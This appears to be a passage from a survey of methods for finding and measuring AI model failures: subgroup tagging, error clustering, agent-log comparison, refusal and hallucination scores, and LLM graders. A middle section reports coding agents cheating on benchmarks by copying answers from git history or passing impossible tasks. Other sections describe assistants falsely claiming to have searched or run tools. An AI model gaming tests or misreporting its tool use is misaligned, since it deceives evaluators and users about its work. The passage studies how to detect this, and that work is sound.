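Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, reverse this shrinkage. Their method is for safety engineers who already know which properties matter, such as a pedestrian's clothing or how much of the person is hidden. It tags the images with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, so that a program can pick the phrase closest to each image. It then passes the tags to SliceLine, with each subgroup's error rate corrected as follows:

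corrected rate = (rate in tagged × b − rate in untagged × (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

For the tagger above, the rates are 15.3% and 2.9%, and the formula recovers the true 30%. If a + b is close to 1, the tags carry almost no information, and the method discards the subgroup.

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate tag quality by having people check 60 samples per attribute. This takes little work, but the estimate is imprecise. If a team checked 60 tagged turns and the true value of a was 0.47, its estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.60. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 24% to 41%, even if everything else were known exactly.

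They tried the method on a public image classifier that should recognise a person in each of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. It often labelled people in hats as objects. People had already annotated the photographs, so the true error rates were available:

| Subgroup | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
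| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

Across the seven subgroups that Gannamaneni and colleagues list, the observed rate was always too low, by 16 points on average. The corrected rate was off by about 10 points on average and was too high in six of the seven. They argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. The correction also removed a misleading result. Before the correction, the worst subgroup appeared to be people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP recognises pale skin poorly, and the method rejected that tag.

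The simple formula fails when the tagger's mistakes are related to the behaviour. Suppose the tagger reads the assistant's reply and identifies arithmetic by the working shown. A reply that presents a calculation as a search result may show no working, so the tagger could miss half of the arithmetic turns with false claims while finding 93% of those without. It would still find 80% overall, but the corrected rate would be 17% instead of 30%. Gannamaneni and colleagues give a fuller formula for such cases but don't use it because it requires too much hand-checking. For the false-search detector, it would be better to give the tagger only the user's message.

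### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Tags can reveal only the patterns that a person or model created tags for. Clustering avoids this limit by grouping texts or images by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar items get similar lists.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set the pattern for much later work. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each example with a model that handles text and the other kind of data together, such as CLIP.
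2. Form clusters whose members are close together and also share the same correct label and the same prediction, so that similar mistakes end up together.
3. Describe each cluster with the phrase whose embedding fits it best.

The Domino paper tests its method on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did badly on at least one known group. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

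Clusters can also be too broad to act on. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the celebrity photographs, its top cluster contained 64% of the people the classifier had failed to recognise, but overlapped only slightly with any of the five worst subgroups in the human annotations.

Text embeddings commonly group examples by topic, which is a problem when looking for types of failure. False search claims about museums would end up near honest answers about museums, and far from false search claims about train times. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model describe what went wrong in each failure, then embedding the question and description together. To name a cluster, the method prompts a language model with a few failures from the cluster's centre and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that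 the tested model got right, which helps show where the pattern stops. For the five models listed, between 32% and 51% of failures still fell outside any cluster.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to having a separate model write the descriptions, because that model has no access to how the mistake came about. They work with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then calculate the answer from those concepts. Their method clusters mistakes by the predicted concepts, then changes one concept at a time and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which examples belong to it. This ties the description closely to the error, but the method would not apply to false search claims, because a chat assistant does not calculate its answers from named concepts.

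### A bad cluster with a harmless concept

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic problem. A model can have a high error rate on a cluster without having one on examples of the concept that people see in it.

A high error rate in a cluster doesn't show that the cluster's topic causes errors. An algorithm that searches for groups with many errors can pick out the bad examples of an ordinary topic. Suppose it returns a cluster of 20 turns about opening hours, 16 of which contain false search claims. If the full sample has 800 turns about opening hours, and only those 16 contain false claims, the rate for the topic is 2%, the same as in the whole sample.

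Johnson and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and produced 60 groups of images: 20 with Domino, 20 with a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 by picking the model's mistakes at random. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups and described where the model seemed to fail. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

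The researchers then looked for images that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points lower than on images of the same object in general. They found enough matching images to judge 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
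|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. More worryingly, students' descriptions of coherent clusters were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. The students also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters, and each gave a different one for 30%.

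The study was small, covering one model and five kinds of object. Even so, it is strong evidence that a cluster's description should be treated as a hypothesis and tested on examples that the clustering algorithm did not choose.

### Collecting every example that fits the concept

SemSlicer is meant for that test. Yang and colleagues cite the problem that Johnson and colleagues found, so they collect all the examples that match a concept, including those the model handled well. In the opening-hours example, SemSlicer would tag the 800 turns instead of the 20, and the apparent pattern would disappear.

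Yang and colleagues used the 26 subgroups with known members to test whether imperfect tags are good enough. Seven of these subgroups had significantly lower accuracy than the rest of their dataset. The best automatic version of SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. This is encouraging, but significance depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the gap. Wrong tags shrink the measured gap, so a weakness in a behaviour with only a few dozen positives could more easily be missed.

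Testing a concept can also show that it was the wrong one. A researcher studying how well models agree with different groups of people asked SemSlicer for texts about gender. Many of the results were related to gender only through words such as "he" or "she". The researcher then realised that the interesting texts were about imbalances of power, ran SemSlicer again with that concept, and mostly agreed with the results, which took about seven minutes to produce.

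### Measuring coherence

Most researchers compare clustering methods by measuring coherence, meaning how far the members of a cluster share one recognisable property. Eyuboglu and colleagues used precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten highest-ranked members that belong to a known group. This metric requires groups that are already labelled, so finding a real but unlabelled pattern doesn't improve a method's score.

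Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that doesn't need such labels. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and then counts the links that stay inside the cluster:

compactness = links between members / number of members

If five turns each link to four neighbours, the score is 4 when all of those neighbours are in the cluster and 1 when only one of each turn's neighbours is.

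Their clustering method searches directly for groups with both high error and high compactness. On a version of the Domino benchmark, its precision-at-10 was between 47% and 61%, depending on why the model was failing, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. It also had the best compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because it was designed to maximise that score. The two measures mostly ranked the methods in the same order, but when the failures came from misleading correlations in the training data, Domino beat an older method called Spotlight on precision and lost to it on compactness.

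Konforti and colleagues score clusters by combining two measures. The first is highest when every example in a cluster received the same wrong answer, and the second is the average similarity between the examples and the cluster's centre. They also lower the scores of very small clusters. The first measure would add nothing for a single yes-or-no behaviour, because every false search claim is the same kind of mistake.

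All these scores help decide which clusters to read first. The objection from Johnson and colleagues still applies, because a cluster of 20 very similar turns about opening hours would score well on compactness.

### Comparing groups already in the log

Logs sometimes already include labels that divide them into useful groups, such as the model version or the task. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses such groups to look for misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. It assumes that misbehaviour is often more common in one group than in others. For example, a model that cheats on a test will take actions that honest models don't.

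Their tool, Hodoscope, works on logs of AI agents:

1. **Split.** Divide each log into single actions, meaning tool calls.
2. **Summarise.** Have a language model write two short lines about each action, one on what the agent did and one on why. The summaries leave out file names and other details of the project, so that the same action in two projects looks alike.
3. **Embed.** Compute an embedding for each summary and place it as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
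4. **Compare.** Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. **Review.** Colour the map by this difference, so that a person can click on the points where one group stands out and read the actions.

The calculation in the fourth step is:

density difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

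If one model's actions have a density of 0.06 at some point on the map, and two other models have densities of 0.01 and 0.02 there, the difference is 0.06 minus the others' average of 0.015, or 0.045. The tool can also produce a ranked list of actions for review. It favours actions with a large difference, and also actions far from those already on the list so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar ones.

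### The answers in the git history

Hodoscope's main discovery was a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The projects still contained their git history, the record of all earlier versions, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. On the map, a cluster of actions involving this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the history and scored the models again:

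| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long when it had to write the code itself. The evidence is less clear for the other models. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then be a difference of only two tasks, which could be partly due to chance.

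A grader might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the exploit.

Hodoscope also found two kinds of cheating that were already known. A model called iQuest-Coder used git history on SWE-bench, in 79 of 4,006 actions. GPT-5 cheated on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and Hodoscope found this by comparing the impossible tasks with the ordinary versions.

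### How much reviewing it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. They repeated each test ten times on random halves of the data. The table gives the averages for the full tool, versions with something removed or replaced, and two alternatives.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
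| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering of outliers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading in random order. On Commit0, that meant reading one action instead of six, which makes little practical difference. The reduction was largest on ImpossibleBench, where cheating made up 1.1% of actions.

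Comparing groups, the central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, reading the densest parts of one model's map worked almost as well. Summaries mattered most for iQuest-Coder, probably because the raw text of an action is full of project names. The tests also start with the reviewer already looking at the right group, so a team with ten models and no reason to suspect any of them would have more to read.

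### Where group comparison fails

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. A behaviour that occurs in very few logs may not form a visible cluster, and a behaviour that is equally common in every group produces no difference in density.

A random sample of 10,000 turns from each of two model versions would contain too few false search claims to form a cluster. If both versions made these claims at the same rate, a larger sample would not help, because the claims would not distinguish one version from the other. The team would need to compare different groups, such as turns with the search tool switched on and turns with it off, or use a sample already enriched by the filter for search-related wording.

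A third problem, specific to this behaviour, is that Hodoscope maps tool calls, but a false search claim is a sentence in the reply without a tool call. The team would have to treat the final reply as an action and include in the reply's summary whether a search had run. Otherwise, the false claim would not appear on the map.

A difference between groups may also be harmless, since two models can prefer different ways of debugging. A person still has to decide which differences are misbehaviour. Once someone recognises a pattern, the team can turn it into a tag, apply it to every turn and test it on a holdout set like any other attribute.

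A team can also give a grader examples of the pattern, but this can help one grader and hurt another. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told graders to look for it. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on ImpossibleBench rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger grader, fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular tricks. A team should compare the grader with and without the examples on labelled turns before keeping them.

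## Measuring failures in text

Once a team has chosen a pattern to detect, it needs a way to score each output. A program can count repeated phrases from the text alone. Recognising a refusal requires some interpretation, checking a factual claim requires a source, and checking an assistant's claim about a search requires a record of what the assistant did.

### Repetition

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. The problem became less severe as instruction-tuning data improved and models grew, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that it has returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in the commercial coding tool Cursor, running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

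The usual scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

repeated share = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The sentence "I checked the site and I checked the site again" has ten words and nine two-word sequences. "I checked", "checked the" and "the site" each occur twice, so six of the nine are distinct and the repeated share is 33%. The share is 25% for three-word sequences and 14% for four-word sequences.

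Most scores combine several n-gram lengths. Eshra and colleagues use sequences of two, three and four tokens. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) calculates the rate of n-grams that occur more than once at each length from one to four, then takes the geometric mean of the four rates. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a reply that repeats several three-word phrases but no four-word phrase would score zero.

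These scores don't measure meaning. A model that makes the same point five times in different words gets a low score, and a song with a chorus gets a high one. Length also affects the scores. Any long text reuses word pairs such as "of the", and a loop at the end of a long, normal answer barely changes the average. Scoring the text in stretches of equal length helps with both length problems.

There is little evidence that people agree with these scores. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Llama-3.1 models had noticeably higher repetition rates than two other model families, and the people evaluating the text noticed this too. But this comparison between models doesn't show that the score identifies the right individual replies.

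### Refusals

The simplest refusal detector is a list of phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I don't" and "I am sorry", and people then review the replies. Without that review, "I don't think the museum opens before nine" would be a false positive, and "That's not something I'll help with" would be missed because it contains none of the phrases.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three people labelled 200 replies. A phrase-matching rule for detecting refusals agreed with the majority label on 80% of them (a kappa of 0.60) and counted more refusals than the people did.

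Trained classifiers seem to do better than phrase matching. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with the classifier WildGuard on replies to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only look unsafe. Three people gave the same label to 401 of the replies. WildGuard matched their label on 96.3% of these, and phrase matching on 90.0%.

WildGuard matched the majority label on only 89.5% of all the replies, including the disputed ones. Many of the disputed replies gave partial help. One said it couldn't give specific advice about bed bugs "as I'm an AI", then offered general information. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. A team should therefore decide how to label partial help before comparing detectors.

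A refusal score also doesn't measure what the model writes when it complies. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxins and used other software to predict whether the results were plausible and toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but about 24% of each model's replies passed every check.

### Unsupported claims

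To score an answer for unsupported claims, a program or model splits it into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and labels each one supported or unsupported. The score is:

supported share = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a user asks about a museum's opening hours and prices, and the answer makes ten claims. The source supports seven, so the supported share is 70%. But one of the seven repeats another in slightly different words, and two are general remarks, such as "museums display objects of interest". Removing those three leaves seven claims, of which the source supports four, or 57%.

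Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found both problems in VeriScore, a tool that scores answers this way. They trained a model to raise a close variant of the supported share, then asked it for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1. When the researchers discarded irrelevant claims, the supported share fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

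The score also ignores omissions. In one comparison, the model with the highest share of supported claims averaged 0.6 claims per answer.

The share of claims counted as supported also depends heavily on the source used to check them. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies written by an untrained baseline model and found 35% of claims supported when they used web searches, but 14% when they used only the subject's Wikipedia article. "Unsupported" often means only that the source doesn't cover the claim.

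Splitting the answer into claims seems to be the easier step. One comparison, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. Other tools can do worse. VeriScore, for example, sometimes treated a bare song title as a claim.

To test the labels, two members of Amatya's team judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. If those rates held for the museum answer, we would expect nearly eight supported claims instead of seven (7 × 0.97 + 3 × 0.35 = 7.8). More importantly, about a third of a detector's alerts would be false. The human labels are not very reliable either, since the two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims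 they both labelled.

The opposite error is to accept a claim that has no support. *EAVer* (2026) defines the false support rate as the share of unsupported claims that a checker labels as supported. This is one minus recall if unsupported claims are the positives. The rate is worth reporting separately because most claims in a typical answer are supported, so a checker that approved everything would have high accuracy.

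### False claims about tool use

"I searched, and the museum opens at nine" reads the same whether or not a search ran. Text alone can show only that the assistant claimed to have searched, so the score has to compare the reply with the tool log:

1. Find every statement in the reply that says or implies that a tool ran.
2. Look for the matching call in the log, checking both the tool and what the assistant asked it to do.
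3. Check that the call actually ran.
4. Mark the turn positive if any statement has no matching call.

The second step matters for calculator hacking because the log contains a browser call for the arithmetic. A check for any browser activity would therefore miss the false claim of a search. OpenAI included this behaviour in its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

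Gurram shows that a text-only score can greatly overstate a model's success. A simple program that accepted any answer sharing certain words with the task description passed 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's records. Gurram's own program passed 5.6%, because it checked the log for the right tools, inputs and changes, and checked that the answer reported the right values. The model had run no tool in 94% of these records, but its answers still named the right city or event.

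Gurram's program had a kappa of only 0.53 with the majority label from the three annotators, but the annotators had judged the records without the correct tool outputs.

Experts who can see the evidence may agree much more closely. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a word search for replies that claimed to have run a computation. The search flagged 26, and automated graders with a written criterion narrowed these to ten. Two experts read each reply alongside the code that had actually run and its output, and confirmed all ten. The study treats its count as a lower bound because a word search misses any phrasing that nobody listed.

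Comparing claims with the log does not test whether the answer matches what the tool returned. An assistant that searched, got a blank page and invented an opening time would pass. Catching the invented time requires checking the answer's claims against the tool's output.

Developers can also make the assistant's claim easier to check. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, agents had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and a program could compare a line like this with the log without interpreting any prose. But this instruction cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%, so a team that wants to know how often the original assistant misbehaves should measure that before adding the status line.

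### Writing criteria for a grader

Graders are most useful when the wording needs interpretation, as with partial refusals or replies that imply a search without mentioning one. Each criterion should be one yes-or-no question that the grader can answer from what it receives.

Published criteria are often flawed. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found many faults in physician-written criteria for grading medical answers when they adapted them for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. One set took off ten points for advising a patient to skip antidepressant doses without asking a psychiatrist, but awarded seven points for suggesting a skipped dose to someone who felt tired. Another criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." In eight of the 79 cases, a criterion checked whether the response had "no factually incorrect information", which one reviewer considered impossible to judge.

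In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, nobody can check whether an answer has the "most up-to-date" information unless the criterion gives a date or source.

A grader needs explicit rules for borderline cases. The grader in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels replies as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. It counts a reply that discusses a harmful request but leaves out the usable details as a refusal, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. WildGuard labelled some requests for clarification as refusals, so the two detectors could produce different refusal rates for the same replies. The researchers tried their rules on 100 replies before grading thousands.

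Examples can clear up misunderstandings about the instructions. Hisada and colleagues' prompt includes an example that pairs the criterion "Is overly verbose" with a good response and tells the grader to answer "false". Otherwise, a grader might answer "true" because the response was good. Examples of the failure itself are riskier, since they made a strong grader worse in the tests of cheating by coding agents.

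### Giving graders logs and reasoning

A grader needs the log to check tool use, but it may not read a long log reliably. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled criteria. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, and 89.4% on logs of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000. Human annotators scored about 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

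Some otherwise good graders struggled with criteria about tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on coding logs overall but 72.1% on tool use. For the false-search detector, a program could extract every search call with its query and status, so the grader reads ten lines instead of the whole log.

The assistant's private reasoning is less useful here, and it might contain a plan to search, which a careless grader could mistake for a search.

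Graders also invent evidence. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that they often did this when they judged that a reply had followed its instructions. One safeguard is to have the grader quote the text it relies on and use a program to check that the quote appears in the reply.

### Sensitivity to order, length and wording

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders with about 541,000 judgements. For the bias tests, each grader chose the better of two answers, then chose again with their order reversed. The least biased grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured one position by 0.2 percentage points. The most biased, Qwen 3 8B, chose its favoured position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a grader with no position bias.

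Repeating the same test would not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet both strongly favoured one position. Public rankings are not a safe guide either, since Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

Length had almost no effect on the grader's choice. The correlation between the difference in length and that choice was below 0.011 for every model, although Norman and colleagues tested this with only one prompt. Work from 2023 had found much larger effects.

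Most behaviour detectors score one output at a time, so they have no answer order to bias them, but they can still be biased by the order in which the possible scores are listed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that graders favour scores in certain positions on the list, and recommends averaging the scores over balanced reorderings of it.

The wording of the prompt may matter more. Gurram tried 17 combinations of grader and prompt on the same 100 records, and kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt moved a single grader's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at those records, so 0.72 is probably too high. Peng and colleagues found that weaker graders were more sensitive to the prompt.

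Some standard remedies for comparing answers don't suit failure detection. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%, which could remove the sentence that contains a false search claim. Its suggestion to give the grader a reference answer suits failure detection better, and for claims about tool use, the log serves as the reference.

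### Agreement with medical experts

A recent study by Hisada and colleagues also compared graders with experts. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. This produced 997 final labels from 77 consultations. Nine grader set-ups then judged the same items.

The main measure was balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The best grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off, scored 0.851. GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest of the graders, at 0.795. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

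This does not show that the grader was better than a physician, because the grader was scored against the final labels, while 0.756 compares two individual physicians. Against the final labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, although their own judgements had helped to determine those labels. On 52 of the original English cases, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

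All nine set-ups were also stricter than the final labels, giving lower scores on average. A team that used one to track a failure rate would need to correct for this strictness, and could mistake a change of grader for a change in the assistant.

### When a fixed rule beats a grader

*The Stability Trap* recommends using code to check anything it can settle, such as word counts, file structure and exact phrases, and saving graders for matters such as tone. These checks still need testing on real outputs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that treated the asterisks marking bold text as the first letter of a word. Another counted eight sentences in a reply that had five, because it included full stops inside a code block. Unlike a grader's errors, these errors are easy to reproduce and can be fixed permanently.

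Fixed rules are especially valuable when the behaviour is rare, because a grader's false alerts can then far outnumber its true ones. The best balanced accuracy that Peng and colleagues found on agent logs was 89.4%. Suppose a grader matched this by catching 89.4% of positives and wrongly flagging 10.6% of negatives. Over one million turns with 200 false search claims, it would produce about 179 true alerts and 106,000 false ones.

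The team could first run the earlier filter, which finds turns that mention searching when no search ran. This would leave 10,000 turns containing 150 of the positives, and the grader would only have to decide whether each reply claims a search or offers one. At the same error rates, the grader would produce about 134 true alerts and 1,040 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.2% to 11%, but recall would fall from 89% to 67%. The filtered turns are harder than average, which could raise the error rate, but the question is narrower than most of those Peng and colleagues tested, which could lower it. The team would have to label a sample of the filtered turns to find out which effect is larger.

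## Measuring failures in images

Failures involving images arise in two tasks: describing pictures and generating them. A model describing a picture may mention something that isn't in it, such as a bench on an empty path, and the picture is the evidence for checking the description. A model generating a picture may contradict the prompt or produce a malformed part, such as a hand with six fingers. Another model usually checks the output, and its mistakes can look like the generator's.

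### Absent objects in captions

The usual measure for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions, one for objects and one for sentences:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

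Suppose a model captions a photo: "A man is riding a bicycle. A dog is running beside him. Behind them are a car and a bench." The photo has no bench. One of the five objects named is therefore missing from the photo, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%. One of the three sentences names a missing object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/3, or 33%.

Some later work calculates the second score per caption rather than per sentence. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of captions that mention an absent object by the total number of captions, so this example would score 100%. The difference hardly mattered in 2018, when a caption was one sentence of about nine words. *See Only When Needed* (2026) describes the per-caption version in its text but prints the per-sentence formula, so it's worth checking which version a published score uses.

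CHAIR is a fixed rule applied by a program, which puts each word into the singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large public set of photographs. "Player" counts as a person, and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. CHAIR counts an object as present if either COCO's labels or people's captions for the photo include it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

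An invented lamp in a caption does not count as an error, because lamps are not among the 80 objects. The matching also ignores context. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) left out "orange" because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit.

### Longer captions and later words

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how someone asks for the caption. Li and colleagues gave the same models two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image":

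| Model | Instruction | Average length | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ (per caption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Short caption | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA | Brief description | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | Short caption | 11.6 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | Brief description | 45.7 | 18.2% | 36.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Brief description | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

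LLaVA had a lower CHAIRᵢ than MultiModal-GPT with the first instruction and a higher one with the second. The per-caption score would rise with caption length even if the model's error rate per object stayed the same. If each object it names has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with three objects contains an error 27% of the time, and a caption with ten objects does 65% of the time.

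When captioning models mention objects that aren't in the picture, they tend to do so late in the caption, so detectors can use an object's position as a shortcut. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors that use signals from the captioning model itself, such as its attention to the picture as it writes a word. Across six models, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.813, while a rule that used only how far through the caption an object appeared reached 0.805.

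To test which detectors relied on position, researchers deleted the sentences before an object and measured the change in its score. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative ones instead, which kept the object's position roughly the same. For two detectors based on attention, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall in the score. Detectors like these will tend to flag a bench that is really in the picture if the caption mentions it last. Their performance also fell almost to chance under a prompt that changed where the hallucinations occurred. Anyone building a caption detector should compare it with the position rule before concluding that it uses information from the picture.

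The evidence that CHAIR agrees with people is modest. Rohrbach and colleagues had people rate captions of 500 images from one to five. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr, a standard caption score, raised the score's correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. These ratings measured overall preference, so they don't show whether CHAIR picks out the right objects. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for caption-hallucination detectors, checked its own labels more directly by rereading 539 labelled sentences against the pictures, and found 97% of the labels correct.

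### POPE's yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid having to interpret captions. It asks the model questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" The usual version has 500 COCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

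- **Random:** any objects that are not in the photo.
- **Popular:** the most common objects in the whole dataset that are not in this photo.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in this photo.

For a photo of a keyboard and a monitor, a random question might ask about a giraffe, and an adversarial one about a computer mouse. The photos and the questions about present objects stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, give results for 17 models, including these two:

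| Absent objects | InternVL2.5-26B: wrong "yes" answers out of 1,500 | F1 | Rank | Ovis2-8B: wrong "yes" answers out of 1,500 | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 94.7% | 1 | 22 | 91.7% | 9 |
| Popular | 229 | 89.6% | 5 | 74 | 90.1% | 1 |
| Adversarial | 361 | 85.9% | 9 | 132 | 88.3% | 1 |

InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily, which raises its POPE score when the absent objects are implausible but lowers it when they are plausible. A POPE score therefore means little without a description of how the absent objects were chosen.

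F1, POPE's main score, can also be misleadingly high for a model that barely uses the picture. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. In the original tests, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the random questions and had an F1 of 68.7%.

This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They based it on LLaVA, whose F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of the instruction. But a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will score about 67% however the question is worded. A model that gave more varied answers would have been a better test.

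The check that POPE's answers match what models write in captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "yes" about all 664 objects it had mentioned in captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. Even so, POPE measures something slightly different from CHAIR, because a model might wrongly agree that there is a mouse on the desk but never mention one unprompted.

### Mistakes in POPE's answer key

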